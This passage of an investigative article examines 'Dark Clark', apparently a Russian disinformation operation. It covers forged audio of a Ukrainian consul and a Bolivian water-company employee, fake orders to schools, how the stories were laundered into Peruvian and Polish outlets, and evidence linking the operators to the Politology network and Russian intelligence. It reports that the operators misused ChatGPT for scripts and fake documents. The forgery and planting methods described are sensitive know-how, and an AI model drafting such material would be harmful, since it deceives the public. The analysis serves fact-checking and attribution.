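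The title of Lupa Media's fact-check names Teleamazonas, one of the country's main television channels, so the video probably posed as one of the channel's reports or at least credited the story to it. Earlier hoaxes in Ecuador had also used the names of television channels. Ecuador Chequea's *Ecuavisa habría publicado que la ministra Mónica Palencia está embarazada* concerns a story that a minister was pregnant, which somebody had attributed to another channel, Ecuavisa. The same site lists a story about a four-day "energy holiday" in October, attributed to Teleamazonas. Nothing connects either story to Russia. Copying a channel's logo takes little skill, and the operators could have picked up the idea from local hoaxers or thought of it themselves.

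A fact-checker can quickly find out whether Teleamazonas broadcast a report by searching its website or calling the newsroom. It takes longer to establish that a government isn't secretly recruiting soldiers. The claim about shell companies makes this harder because it explains in advance why the government's name appears on no contract. A viewer who already believes the story can take the lack of evidence as a sign that the government has hidden its role well. A reporter could look up a named company in the commercial register, but Johnson doesn't name any.

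Some facts also made the story more plausible. Latin Americans, particularly Colombians, do fight for Ukraine. In early 2024 President Noboa planned to give old Soviet-made military equipment to the United States, which intended to pass it on to Ukraine. He dropped the plan after Russia objected and restricted imports of Ecuadorian bananas. Ecuadorians who remembered that dispute might not have found it absurd to claim that the government was now sending men.

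Russia has itself been accused of covert recruitment. In 2023 Cuba's government said it had uncovered a network recruiting Cubans to fight for Russia. The video made a similar accusation against Ukraine, and it served both of the operation's aims by making Ukraine look desperate for foreign soldiers and Noboa look willing to supply them.

### The consul

The audio of the Ukrainian consul is the least documented of the forgeries. Johnson writes of "clips", so there were probably at least two, but he doesn't give their wording or date. He also doesn't say where they appeared or who exposed them.

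An insult that a diplomat supposedly made in private is difficult to disprove because it leaves no trace apart from the recording. A reporter investigating a claim of secret recruitment can look for contracts, money or recruits, and people in La Paz can check a claim about their water supply by turning on a tap. The consul's denial proves little, because a consul who had made the remark would also deny it. The denial becomes stronger only if the recording contains a detail that can be shown to be false, such as a meeting on a day when the consul was abroad, and a careful forger would leave such details out.

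Antoniuk reports that the operators had ChatGPT write scripts for audio recordings. A script that contained the consul's words and was older than the clip would be the best evidence of forgery, more convincing than any denial, because it would show that somebody had invented the insults. Neither Antoniuk nor Johnson mentions a script for these particular clips. OpenAI may well have had one, because it is hard to see how else the company could be sure that the recordings were false, but that is a guess.

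The audio attacked Ukraine's reputation more crudely than the school event in Lima did, because it contained an insult to Ecuadorians that anyone in Ecuador could understand.

### The water recording

In May 2026, during anti-government protests in Bolivia, the operators released a recording of a supposed employee of the state water company, who warned that a state of emergency was imminent and that the authorities would soon cut La Paz's water supply. Johnson's article links to the government's denial, a picture posted on Facebook.

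The protests made this story much more effective than it would have been in a quiet month. A government facing street protests might consider emergency powers, and people might expect it to use them against the protesters. If officials were also about to cut off the water, they would seem to be punishing the whole city. That gave even people who had stayed at home, and perhaps had no strong views about the protests, a reason to be angry or frightened.

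Water is also a sensitive subject in Bolivia. In 2000, protests over water prices in Cochabamba forced the government to cancel a private company's contract. In 2016, a drought led to weeks of rationing in parts of La Paz, which many people who heard the recording would have remembered.

A warning that the water will be cut off can produce some of its own evidence. If enough households fill their tubs and tanks at the same time, the pressure drops, and neighbours who see only a trickle from the tap may conclude that the cut-off has begun. There is no report that this happened in La Paz. A rumour that Bolivia would limit cash withdrawals from banks could also produce its own evidence, because if many people believed it and withdrew their cash, the banks might have to impose a limit. Both stories concerned necessities that people would rush to secure. According to BlackSeaNews, the operators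 counted the banking rumour as their own work, but it is uncertain whether they started it or merely took credit for it.

### Why an unknown employee is hard to refute

A forged recording of an unnamed employee is harder to disprove than one of a minister, though it may seem less important. A minister can deny a recording on television the same evening, and reporters can compare it with years of speeches. With an unnamed employee, there may be no such person to come forward and deny it, and reporters have no genuine recording for comparison.

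The water company could say that it did not recognise the voice, but it could not easily show that none of its staff had ever said such a thing. Even if it questioned them all, an employee who had leaked a secret would have every reason to keep quiet. A manager who called the recording false after an hour would be claiming to know more than he could have found out in that time.

The government was in a better position because it knew its own plans. It could deny that it intended to declare an emergency or close the valves, without having to establish who was speaking. But a government with a secret plan would probably have denied it too, and protesters were the least likely to take the government's word. The most convincing refutation was for the water to keep running, though this would take days. Even then, a believer could say that the leak had made the government change its mind.

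An ordinary job also makes the speaker more believable. A technician who has to close a valve would hear about it beforehand and would have no obvious political reason to lie. The job makes the claim about the water more believable than the claim about the state of emergency, which the cabinet would decide and a water-company employee could know about only second hand. A listener worried about the water might not notice the difference, but a reporter should have.

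### Scripts and voices

ChatGPT's reported role in the recordings was to write scripts, probably including those for the consul clips and the water recording.

It is not known how the operators made the voices, so it is too early to call any of these recordings a deepfake (an AI-made imitation of a real person).

The consul and the water employee posed different problems for a forger. The consul is a real person, so the voice had to convince anyone who knew it. Speech software can copy a voice from a short sample, and a diplomat's interviews or speeches would provide one. But most Ecuadorians have presumably never heard the consul, so an actor with a suitable accent might have deceived them just as well.

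For the water employee, the operators needed only a voice that people in La Paz would accept as local, not an imitation of a particular person. They could have paid a Bolivian to read a page of text or used software with a convincing Spanish voice. With software, fewer people would have known the secret, which is a reason to suspect that the operators used it, but not proof.

This uncertainty also limits what can be learned from experiments in which people try to tell cloned voices from real ones. If an actor read the script, a listener could correctly judge the voice to be human and still wrongly believe the recording was genuine. Volunteers in these experiments also usually know that some of the voices are artificial. Someone in La Paz who came across the recording during a week of protests had no such warning, and was probably thinking about water rather than whether the voice was real.

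A laboratory can test a sound file for traces of speech software. This is more useful in the consul's case, where finding traces would be strong evidence of forgery. Finding none would prove little in either case, because an actor's recording would have no such traces and repeated copying between phones can destroy them.

Other Russian operators had used ChatGPT for scripts before Dark Clark. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an operation called Stop News, whose operators typically pasted a long Russian text into ChatGPT and asked for the script of a short video in the style of a news report. They had earlier used an unusual number of generated images, but later they relied more on text and rarely generated images. The Ecuadorian recruitment video may also have started as a ChatGPT script, especially if it imitated a Teleamazonas report. But Antoniuk mentions scripts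 only for audio, so there is no direct evidence that ChatGPT was used for the video.

### Leaked documents and forged letters

Antoniuk reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Neither she nor Johnson identifies any of them, so the purpose of each document and the institution that supposedly wrote it are unknown.

More is known about the forged orders to schools. The Ecuadorian one called for the oath to Noboa and Erik Prince, and Johnson's article offers some new support for linking it to Dark Clark. Johnson writes that OpenAI cites denials by government officials, and there he links to a post by Gilda Alcívar, the Ecuadorian education minister who condemned the oath. This suggests that OpenAI itself connects the oath with the operation. The only other source for that connection is BlackSeaNews.

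A fake leak is harder for an institution to disown than a fake order. Nobody expects to find a leaked memo in a register of outgoing documents, and readers expect the institution to deny that it is genuine. Few people outside the ministry know its internal papers well enough to notice strange formatting. The forger also needs people only to pass the document on, not to obey it.

The weakest point of such a forgery is its origin. A journalist who receives a leaked memo will want to know who leaked it and whether that person had access to it, and someone using an anonymous account has no good answer. Forgers can try to avoid these questions by placing the document somewhere readers already trust, as happened in Poland six years earlier.

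### The Polish general's letter

On 22 April 2020 a forged letter appeared on the website of Poland's War Studies Academy under the name of its rector, Brigadier General Ryszard Parafianowicz. It denounced the ruling party, Law and Justice, and called on Poles to reject the "American occupation" of their country. Hackers had broken into the site and posted the letter, as Bush, Gielewska and Kurzynski describe in an investigation for the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online platforms.

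The timing was deliberate, as it was in La Paz. Poland was taking part in Defender-Europe 20, a military exercise that Russia openly opposed, so a Polish general who objected to American troops would have been very useful to Moscow that month.

The hackers also gave the letter press coverage. Three Polish websites, prawy.pl, lewy.pl and ono24.info, carried articles about the general's "scandalous letter" under identical headlines. The owner of the first two said that hackers had broken in, and Bush and colleagues found evidence of this in old articles that somebody had rewritten without changing their publication dates. The text could be shared through a link without appearing on the site as a new article, which the administrators might have noticed.

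Fake Facebook accounts then spread the articles. The first posted a link at 1:58 p.m. Three minutes later a second account began posting, and it reached ten groups in six minutes. Bush and colleagues counted at least 57 such posts over about 13 hours, all by accounts associated with Niezależny Dziennik Polityczny (NDP), a website that called itself an independent political journal. Ordinary users then shared the articles, which spread to hundreds of groups and drew more than 3,000 interactions before the academy and the owners of the sites removed them.

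The headline attacked the ruling party, so it appealed to the party's opponents on both the left and the far right. In the comments the researchers read, people did not doubt the letter, and some called the general a "man of honor" for writing it.

The earlier operation did not need generative AI. The people behind it attributed an inflammatory statement to a credible person, released it at a tense moment and worded it so that people who were already angry would want to believe it. Dark Clark's forgers did much the same with a consul and a water-company employee. NDP had also already used what appeared to be text-to-speech software in YouTube videos, in Polish full of mistakes. A language model would have corrected those mistakes, a real but modest improvement for the forger.

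The Polish forgers had the harder technical job because they had to break into several websites. Hacking the academy's site made their letter more credible, since doubtful readers could follow a link and find it there. In a hack-and-leak operation, hackers usually steal genuine documents and publish them elsewhere. Here they planted a false document on the site they had hacked, which Bush and colleagues call a "rather ingenious variation". But the general, who was alive, could deny writing the letter, and the academy could stop much of the damage by deleting the page, which is not possible with an audio file that people copy from phone to phone.

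Kamil Basaj of the Polish foundation Info Ops did not find the forged letter's reach especially impressive. He suggested that it might have been a test of how people would react, or that the operators might have wanted the published pages as material for later operations. The Duran, a website that publishes pro-Russian content, ran an English version the same day under the name of an author who had been behind other false stories about Poland.

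### Tracing a forgery to its maker

The Polish case also shows how outsiders can link a forgery to a group without reading its chats. The academy could establish that the letter was false, but that did not reveal who had planted it. Bush and colleagues made the link by looking at who had shared the articles first. The NDP accounts posted links to the pages shortly after they appeared, although the websites' own social media accounts never mentioned them, so whoever ran the NDP accounts very probably knew about the break-in.

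Two of NDP's supposed staff used stolen profile pictures. The site published an average of 34 articles a week on a normal working schedule but carried no advertising and asked for no donations, so somebody was evidently paying for it. This evidence pointed to probable Russian backing but did not identify a specific agency. The Polish special services said only that the attack "corresponds to Russian actions".

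No comparable tracing is available for the forgeries in Ecuador and Bolivia. Lupa Media's fact-check and the Bolivian government's denial concern whether the claims were true, not who invented them. Johnson writes only that the fact-checks and denials "appear" to be responses to Dark Clark's propaganda.

The caution is sensible because the operators took credit for other people's work. Lupa Media published its fact-check about seven months before OpenAI's report, so an operator could have read it and then claimed the video as his own. The best evidence of who made the video would be which TikTok account uploaded it first and who was logged in to that account at the time. TikTok may be able to find that out, but OpenAI cannot.

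## How invented stories reached newspapers and politicians

A Peruvian newspaper reported the Lima school event on 26 June 2026, a Polish magazine did so six days later, and a Polish member of the European Parliament then reacted to it. The writers seem to have been right that a school showed its pupils a portrait of Stepan Bandera, but they wrongly held Ukraine's diplomats responsible. The school had very probably acted on a forged order.

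Darren Linvill of Clemson University, speaking to NPR about Russian operations in general, called the technique "narrative laundering". As with money laundering, the aim is to pass a claim through reputable sources until people stop asking where it came from.

### Two posts on X

La Razón ran a friendly article that presented the event as a way of bringing Peruvians and Ukrainians closer together. About a third of the text covered other matters, such as President Volodymyr Zelensky's remarks to NATO allies in Brussels and a European Union payment of 2.8 billion euros to Kyiv.

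The newspaper named two sources for the event itself, both users of the social network X. One wrote that the embassy had promoted the activity and described the portraits as showing "heroes of Ukraine". The other, whom the newspaper called a Ukrainian citizen, congratulated the teachers and pupils and said that a friend who worked at the school had told her about it. The article also refers to posts by "the organisers" without identifying them. It quotes nobody from the embassy or the school.

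It is unclear who the two users were. They may be real people who believed what they had heard, since the school's staff had an order that mentioned the embassy. Or the operators may have run the accounts themselves, since a post by a Ukrainian in Peru who was pleased to see her heroes honoured would have suited their purpose. No source connects either account to the operation. The age of the accounts and their earlier posts could offer a first clue, and X could check where the users logged in.

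The newspaper could have checked the claim about the embassy with one telephone call, as both are in Lima. It could also have looked for pictures of the event on the embassy's social media pages, since embassies usually publish pictures of cultural events they sponsor. Reporters tend to check accusations more carefully than good news, so the article's flattering treatment of everyone in it may have helped it get past the editors.

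The paragraph about the embassy's supposed teaching materials on the Volhynia massacre looks out of place in a Lima newspaper. Few Peruvians have heard of Volhynia, but in Poland few accusations could damage a Ukrainian embassy more than disputing the insurgents' guilt. If the operators influenced the posts that La Razón used, this paragraph is the most likely sign of their influence. But a sincere Ukrainian nationalist might also have raised the subject, so the paragraph doesn't prove the operators were involved.

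A second Peruvian outlet, Extra, reported the event. Judging by the web address of the article, which NPR links to, its headline mentioned a controversy at a Lima school and a debate about historical figures. That is closer to what the operators wanted than La Razón's article, which does not accuse Ukraine of anything. According to Lautman, the operators told their superior that they had got articles published accusing Ukraine of spreading extremist ideology in Latin America. NPR does not say whether Extra contacted the embassy or which newspaper published first.

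### From Lima to Warsaw

On 2 July the Polish nationalist magazine Myśl Polska published an article by Mateusz Piskorski, a former member of the Polish parliament who has long argued for closer ties with Russia. The article's title translates roughly as "Zelensky as Bandera's successor". Disinfo Digest says that Piskorski used Peruvian press reports to describe the event at the Romeo Luna Victoria school, and accused Ukrainian diplomacy of promoting a nationalist version of history.

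In Lima, the embassy's supposed support had been a pleasant detail, but Piskorski made it his main point, and his title stated the conclusion that the three portraits suggested. He did not need to invent anything, because a Peruvian newspaper had already reported that the embassy was involved. The newspaper was evidently friendly to Ukraine, which probably made the story more convincing, since Polish readers had no obvious reason to suspect it of making the story up, as they might have suspected a hostile outlet.

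Piskorski could have asked the Ukrainian embassy in Warsaw or Lima, and either would presumably have denied the story. A careful writer could have reported the denial and left the question open. But a writer in Poland could hardly have discovered the forgery before Lima's education authorities warned schools about it.

No source shows that Piskorski knew where the story came from. His political views explain why he would have wanted to publish it without prompting, but they don't show that he knew its origin. How he found it is unknown. He may have read it in the Peruvian press or seen it on social media, or somebody may have sent it to him. The operators claimed credit for the Polish coverage, but they would have had the same reason to do so if he had found the story on his own.

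The subject suited Russia's aims in Poland. RUSI's commentary argues that Russian disinformation there exploits historical grievances rather than trying to make people like Russia, which would fail in a country that remembers Soviet domination. PISM suggests that Russia may hope to stop Poland's exhumations in Ukraine and sabotage Ukraine's integration with the rest of Europe. Polish readers who believe that Ukrainian embassies teach foreign children to doubt the Volhynia massacre are less likely to support Ukraine joining the European Union.

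The story's appearance during the Polish-Ukrainian dispute may have been luck. The operators said they had written to the schools in May. They could have expected Bandera's name to cause trouble in Poland at almost any time, but they are unlikely to have known how tense relations would be when the story appeared. Four days before the first dated Peruvian article, a network of automated accounts known as Matryoshka was already blaming the dispute on "Nazism" among Ukraine's elites, the monitoring group Antibot4Navalny told the Kyiv Independent. There is no evidence that Matryoshka spread the school story.

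### The member of the European Parliament

NPR reports that the Myśl Polska article led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. Because of this reaction, OpenAI considered the operation the widest-reaching it had found.

NPR does not name the politician. The title of Disinfo Digest's analysis includes the name "Braun" alongside Piskorski's. Grzegorz Braun, the leader of a far-right party, has sat in the European Parliament since 2024, so he is very probably the person NPR meant. Nothing shows that he knew a Russian operation was behind the event.

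If the politician was Braun, he could have made the same suggestion without the school story, because he had campaigned for years against what he calls the "Ukrainisation" of Poland. The idea also had support outside the far right. In 2017 Poland's foreign minister said the country would refuse entry to Ukrainians with extreme anti-Polish views, and in 2025 President Karol Nawrocki proposed making it a crime to promote Bandera's ideology. The article gave the politician an occasion to speak but probably didn't change his opinion.

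The politician could also defend his suggestion, which concerned people who want to enter Poland, whether or not the embassy had organised the event in Lima. Proof that the order was forged would have refuted Piskorski's accusation against Ukrainian diplomats, but the politician would not have had to withdraw anything.

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI found the politician's reaction in some of the matching articles in the Peruvian and Polish press. If Piskorski's article prompted that reaction, at least one later article must have reported it. That article might have been Peruvian, which would mean the story had returned to the country where it started.

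OpenAI wrote in its summary that the fake "both fed on, and fed into, historical tensions" between Ukrainians and Poles. There is good evidence that it drew on those tensions. Whether it added to them is harder to show, because the effect of one magazine article would be difficult to separate from that of everything else in the middle of the worst crisis in years.

### Corrections

Bot Mutiny, Lautman and NPR mention no correction or retraction by La Razón, Extra or Myśl Polska. They were writing about OpenAI's findings rather than the newspapers, so they may have missed a correction.

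The official warning would not have reached many of the people who had read the articles. UGEL 06 addressed its circular of 20 July to school heads, in administrative language, and a reader in Poland had almost no chance of seeing it. A Peruvian reporter who obtained the circular could have written a good news story about it, since an unknown person had impersonated a public authority and fooled at least one school.

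Polish readers had to wait longer for an analysis. Disinfo Digest published one on 22 October, 112 days after Piskorski's article, with "Russian provocation" in the title.

An outlet may also feel it has nothing to retract. La Razón reported an event that seems to have taken place, and attributed some details to social media. But it said in its headline that the embassy had brought the activity to the school, and it needs to correct that claim. Deleting the whole article would be worse than correcting it, because that would remove evidence of how the story spread and might make readers think the event never happened.

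### Four routes into an outlet

An operation can get a story into an outlet it does not own in several ways, which leave different evidence behind:

| Route | What the outsider supplies | Who usually writes the article | Evidence in the Lima case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tip about a real event | Information, perhaps with a photograph | The outlet's reporter | Possible, but no message to a newsroom has come to light |
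| Pitched article | A finished text and an author's name | The outsider | None |
| Paid placement | Money, usually with a text | The outsider or the outlet | None |
| Pickup from social media | Posts that anyone can read | The outlet's reporter | La Razón cites two posts on X |

Pickup from social media is therefore the only documented route, and it is uncertain whether the operators had anything to do with the posts. The routes can also overlap, since someone could publish a post on X and then send a reporter the link. The resulting article would look the same as if the reporter had found the post independently.

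La Razón's photograph has a WhatsApp file name, but this is weak evidence that a stranger sent it in as a tip. An image of the newspaper's own front page, published four days later, has the same kind of file name, so the staff evidently use WhatsApp for their own pictures.

The school could provide better evidence of where La Razón got the published picture. If the school sent it only to the address on the forged order, La Razón must have got it from the operators, directly or through somebody else. If a teacher also posted it online, anyone could have passed it on.

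It is well documented that operators in the Iranian operation, which OpenAI exposed at the same time, pitched articles to editors under false names. OpenAI's report has a "Planting articles" heading in its section on Iran but not in its section on Dark Clark. This is a small sign that OpenAI knew less, or had less to say, about how the Russian operators approached the press.

OpenAI suspects that Dark Clark is linked to a network called Politology. According to Lautman, the journalists' network Forbidden Stories and its partners found that Politology's operatives had recruited journalists and paid local outlets to publish stories. This is a reason to look for payments in the Dark Clark case, but it is not evidence that La Razón, Extra or Myśl Polska received any.

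Peruvian readers had already seen paid foreign propaganda. In February 2025 OpenAI described an operation it called Sponsored Discontent, in which a likely Chinese actor used ChatGPT to produce Spanish articles criticising the United States. The articles appeared on news sites in Peru and other Latin American countries, and some were labelled as sponsored. Readers who see such a label at least know that somebody paid to publish the article, although they may not know who. The outlet should also have a record of the payment.

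La Razón's article had no such label and was credited to the newsroom, so readers had no reason to think that anyone outside the newspaper had an interest in it. If Dark Clark's operators caused the article, they also avoided having to write it, but they could not choose its words. The Chinese actor could decide exactly what its articles said about the United States, whereas Dark Clark's operators got a cheerful piece about friendship between peoples and needed a Polish writer to turn it into an accusation.

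These differences also affect how an editor can check a story. An editor who receives a pitched article can ask for a video call with the author, and one who is offered money can ask who is paying. Neither precaution would have helped in Lima, where the newspaper's own staff wrote the article and the event was real. They needed to ask the embassy whether it was behind the event.

### The Brazilian influencer and the Bolivian banks

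The operators also counted two more stories as their own work, one that a Brazilian influencer had been sold to Ukraine and one that Bolivia would limit cash withdrawals from banks. BlackSeaNews, reporting at third hand, is the only source for either claim and does not say where or when the stories appeared.

The content of the Brazilian story is uncertain. It may have been about human trafficking, a recruiter who delivered the influencer to the Ukrainian army, or an influencer who "sold out" by taking Ukrainian money for favourable posts. OpenAI wrote in English and BlackSeaNews in Ukrainian, so a translator could easily have turned one meaning into another. Any of these versions would have damaged Ukraine's reputation, but a fact-checker would have to investigate each one differently. BlackSeaNews calls the story fabricated without citing a fact-check or a denial.

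The Bolivian rumour could have started without Russian help. Bolivia has been short of dollars since 2023, and its banks have restricted how many dollars customers can withdraw, so people might well have expected another limit. Even if the operators did spread the rumour, they may only have amplified an existing one.

The only evidence linking the operators to either story is their own claim. The false story about President Javier Milei's dogs has a somewhat stronger link to Russia, through Politology.

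It is also possible that neither story reached a newspaper. BlackSeaNews describes the Bolivian story only as rumours, and a warning about the banks can spread quickly through family chat groups without press coverage.

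## Who was behind it: leaked documents and the Politology link

OpenAI has not named any organisation, ministry or intelligence agency as the one behind Dark Clark, but some later reports have. BlackSeaNews states as fact that Politology ran the campaign. According to the summary line of Dubrovsky's *"Темная Кларк" Кремля*, an article for the Russian service of Radio Free Europe, Russia's special services invented Mia Clark.

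OpenAI only suspects a connection between Dark Clark and Politology. Blaming Russian intelligence for Dark Clark requires showing that the operation belonged to Politology and that Politology answers to the Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR). Journalists have good evidence that Politology answers to the SVR, but the evidence that Dark Clark belonged to Politology is much weaker.

### Politology and the leaked files

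Politology developed alongside the Wagner Group, Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenary force, and tried to influence politics in the countries where Wagner fought. Its staff call it "the Company", so it is also known in Spanish as La Compañía. In January 2023 the United States sanctioned it, under the name Africa Politology, for acting on Prigozhin's behalf. Prigozhin died that August, two months after his men marched on Moscow, but many of his political specialists kept working.

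Much of the public evidence about what they did next comes from 76 internal documents, totalling 1,431 pages in Russian, that an anonymous source leaked to the editor of The Continent, a pan-African newspaper. The newspaper shared them with other newsrooms. The documents include strategic plans, staff biographies, accounts and summaries of campaigns, according to *Propaganda Machine* (Peruchon and Layan, 2026), an article for Forbidden Stories.

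The newsrooms concluded that the documents were authentic after searching public sources, comparing the contents with earlier investigations and consulting European security sources. The security sources are unnamed and may have their own reasons to expose Russian operations. But much of the material would be tedious to forge. It includes airline tickets, taxi journeys and an order for 245 carnations on the first anniversary of Prigozhin's death.

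Even authentic documents can contain false claims of success. Peruchon and Layan found that Politology's staff praised their own work, left out their failures and sometimes took credit for what other organisations had done. Dark Clark's operators had the same habit, but it is so common in reports written for a boss that it can't be used to identify them.

*Sixty Russian agents identified* (Layan, Peruchon and Álvarez Jurado, 2026) names more than 60 operatives, at least 17 of whom had worked for Prigozhin. Politology had 98 agents in May 2024, and All Eyes on Wagner's *A new chef in the kitchen* (2026) puts its budget at about $750,000 a month for most of that year. In December 2025, Politology still had at least 52 people at its St Petersburg headquarters.

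The evidence of SVR control is unusually detailed. In December 2023, according to Layan and colleagues, the SVR arranged a meeting with Sergei Mashkevich, Politology's global project manager, to set up a secret channel for money. In a document prepared for the meeting, someone affiliated with the SVR asked how Politology could spend the transfers so that they looked normal to Russian regulators. Two companies, Intertechtrade and JSC Inter, signed a contract on 20 December. The journalists believe the SVR used them to pass on its money.

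The preparatory document was not part of the original leak, and the journalists do not say where they got it. Peruchon and Layan concede that the money is hard to trace because Politology received some of it in cash. They rely on European security sources for the claim that the SVR was directly supervising the work by the end of 2023. The evidence as a whole makes SVR control probable, but no court has tested it.

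The latest document in the original leak dates from 6 November 2024, more than a year before the earliest dated Dark Clark forgery. The leaked documents can therefore show what Politology was like and whether it resembled Dark Clark, but they cannot identify who wrote to schools in Lima in May 2026.

### Cartier collars and graffiti

The two operations come closest in Argentina. MercoPress (2026) reports that Politology paid for more than 250 articles in at least 23 Argentine digital outlets between June and October 2024 to discredit President Javier Milei. Euromaidan Press' *A 26-year-old Russian flew into Argentina to break Milei* puts the cost at at least $283,100. One article accused Milei of spending $64,000 on Cartier collars for his cloned dogs, and another accused him of sending a team to sabotage a Chilean gas pipeline.

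The collar story was well chosen. Milei does own dogs cloned from an earlier pet, and Álvarez Jurado (2026) notes that he was cutting budgets, pensions and subsidies that year. A reader who knew about the clones and had just lost a subsidy might find the collars easy to believe.

Dark Clark's operators told their superior that the story was theirs. Politology has a stronger claim to it, because the leaked files include records of payments for articles as well as boasts about them. But those records are not wholly reliable either. openDemocracy's *Fake authors, fake stories* is part of the same joint investigation, whose reporters interviewed people at 15 of the outlets. Álvarez Jurado writes that all 15 denied taking money from Russian agents. Two sources told openDemocracy that they had received money for some articles, though far less than Politology had recorded. The money came through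 an intermediary, who said it was from Argentine businesspeople.

These statements can all be true, since an editor paid by a supposed local businessman would not think he had taken Russian money. They also show that several people worked on the same articles. Somebody invented the stories, a manager approved the payments, and an intermediary took the stories to the newspapers. A contractor who had worked on the collar story could truthfully claim it without being on Politology's staff.

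The graffiti is weaker evidence than the collars, which are more distinctive because somebody had to make them up. Politology did pay for graffiti elsewhere. In September 2024 it spent $3,400 in Angola on graffiti and a demonstration against a visit by President Joe Biden, according to Layan and colleagues. But plenty of people in Buenos Aires would write insults about Milei on a wall without being paid.

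The dates of the operators' claims matter more than their subject. Álvarez Jurado published her account of the Argentine campaign on 2 April 2026. If the operators claimed the collar story and the graffiti before then, they either knew something about Politology's work or picked two of its projects by chance. After that date, anyone looking for work to take credit for could have found the collar story in press coverage of the leak. Antoniuk, Johnson and Lautman do not date the claims.

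### Questions about Politology

Johnson reports that the operators asked ChatGPT about Politology "far more" than about any other Russian organisation. Lautman says they also asked repeatedly about Wagner.

Politology's staff had good reason to ask a chatbot about their own employer in 2026. In February, journalists published the names of dozens of their colleagues, the address of their St Petersburg office and the names of two companies said to hide the SVR's money. Employees would want to know what else foreigners had found out, and a chatbot could search and summarise coverage in languages they did not read.

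The wording of the prompts matters because an outsider might ask for different reasons. Someone who asks whether the press has mentioned a particular colleague sounds like an insider, while someone who asks how Politology gets articles into Argentine newspapers sounds more like a competitor or a new contractor learning the trade. The comparison with other organisations is also hard to interpret without numbers, since "far more" could mean hundreds of questions or a dozen.

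### Four explanations

At least four explanations fit what OpenAI found:

| Explanation | Why they asked about Politology | Why they claimed the collars and graffiti | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| They worked for Politology | To follow coverage of their employer | It was their own organisation's work | OpenAI could not establish that the organisation was the same |
| They were a contractor or an offshoot | To keep up with a client or former employer | They had helped with it, or cited it as past experience | No known contract, payment or shared employee |
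| They were a competitor | To study a rival's methods | They stole a rival's success | A well-informed superior might notice |
| They were padding their reports | To find successes to borrow | They borrowed these | It does not explain why they favoured Politology |

The explanations overlap, since either a contractor or an employee could pad a report. OpenAI caught the operators padding their reports, which would account for both kinds of evidence, since they could have asked about Politology to claim its successes.

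A competitor is also plausible, because Politology is not the only company in this business. In March 2024 the United States sanctioned the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company, over a campaign that imitated European news websites. Such firms would want to know how a rival had won its funding. But stealing the rival's work would be risky if both reported to the same state customer, because the customer would know which of them it had paid.

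The choice of countries suggests a closer connection. Politology sent seven specialists to La Paz in July 2024 to help President Luis Arce, whom many Bolivians accused of staging a coup attempt against himself. Layan and colleagues report that the team planned an office for 15 to 20 people and bought 40 phones and 80 SIM cards. The venture failed, and Politology moved the agents elsewhere. Dark Clark's recording about the water supply appeared in May 2026, when Arce was in prison, and embarrassed his successor's government. Having lost its ally, Politology would have had a motive to make trouble for the new president, and without an office in Bolivia it would have had to do so from a distance. But any other Russian group hostile to the new government could have done the same.

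The methods also look alike. Before Namibia's 2024 presidential election, Politology circulated a forged letter in which Britain appeared to finance the opposition in return for oil benefits, and officials issued a denial. Politology also ran campaigns against Ukraine in several African countries, and claimed to have unfurled a banner against support for Kyiv at an Argentine football match. But forgery is weak evidence of who was responsible, because other operations linked to Russia have also forged letters, including one in a Polish general's name in 2020.

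Layan and colleagues identify Ilya Savelyev as an SVR officer in regular contact with Politology's managers. He was Russia's consul in Mumbai in 2015, which may be relevant to the Social Research Center's interest in India. This is weak evidence of a link, because many Russian officials have served in India and no source connects him with the centre or with Mia Clark.

The operation more likely than not had some connection to Politology, but a contractor or offshoot fits the evidence about as well as Politology itself. It is reasonable to suspect Politology, but the evidence does not justify naming it as the operator.

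### The ChatGPT and Claude invoices

In July 2026, three months before OpenAI described Dark Clark, *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (All Eyes on Wagner, 2026) showed that at least one man in the network had used Western chatbots. All Eyes on Wagner had obtained invoices from April and May 2026 for basic subscriptions costing a little over €20 a month each. The invoices listed a billing address in central Madrid, in a building where tourists can rent apartments.

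The invoices also carried two email addresses. The researchers looked up other accounts that used these addresses, which led them to Artur Tevosyan, Politology's coordinator in the Central African Republic. One address contained "nerimbaud", part of a pseudonym he had used when translating for a Russian ultranationalist publication.

One OpenAI invoice bore the name David Denis. A man of that name had worked at the French embassy in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, until January 2026. From March, media outlets affiliated with Politology ran a smear campaign against him. The researchers suggest that Tevosyan used the name as a joke. If so, the joke links an otherwise ordinary invoice to the campaign.

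All Eyes on Wagner does not explain how it got the invoices, but it checked them with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI matched the subscriptions to a group of ChatGPT accounts, some already inactive, and suspended them. It said the users had mainly translated and summarised press reviews about the Central African Republic and done research in public sources. Anthropic said it was investigating.

Nothing ties these accounts to Dark Clark, though some of the work was similar. The sums were small enough that Tevosyan could have paid them himself, so the invoices do not prove that Politology bought chatbot subscriptions for its staff in general.

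The accounts are more useful for comparison with Dark Clark's. By July OpenAI knew of a group of accounts used by someone in Politology, and it could have checked whether they shared payment details, devices or connections with Dark Clark's. In October it still could not say that the organisation was the same. An obvious match would probably have led to a firmer statement. The lack of one is slight evidence against the same small team having run both, but it is little help in judging whether both belonged to a network with dozens of employees in different countries.

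### Russian and Argentine responses

Neither the SVR nor the people named in the leaked documents answered Forbidden Stories' questions. The Russian embassy in Buenos Aires rejected the accusations of disinformation in the Argentine part of the investigation and called openDemocracy's report "anti-Russian material", according to Euromaidan Press. Antoniuk, Johnson and Lautman mention no Russian response to OpenAI's findings about Dark Clark.

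Argentina's intelligence agency had already accused five Russian residents in June 2025 of trying to build a group loyal to Russia that would run disinformation campaigns, as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Argentinian intelligence uncovers Russian influence and disinformation network* (2025) reports. The agency named Lev Andriashvili and his wife, Irina Yakovenko, as the leaders. Andriashvili denied any involvement and said the couple had never contacted media outlets, journalists or politicians in Argentina. Buenos Aires Herald's *Leaked documents allege Argentine outlets paid to push pro-Russia content* notes that the couple's names came from the government, not from the leaked files, so the leak does not independently confirm the accusation against them.

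On 1 May 2026 Argentine officers arrested Dmitry Novikov, a 26-year-old Russian whom officials describe as a senior figure in La Compañía. A judge ordered his detention pending deportation, which is not a criminal conviction. Dark Clark's operators apparently sent their false order to schools in Lima later that month, so if he belonged to the same organisation, it could operate without him.

### What would settle it

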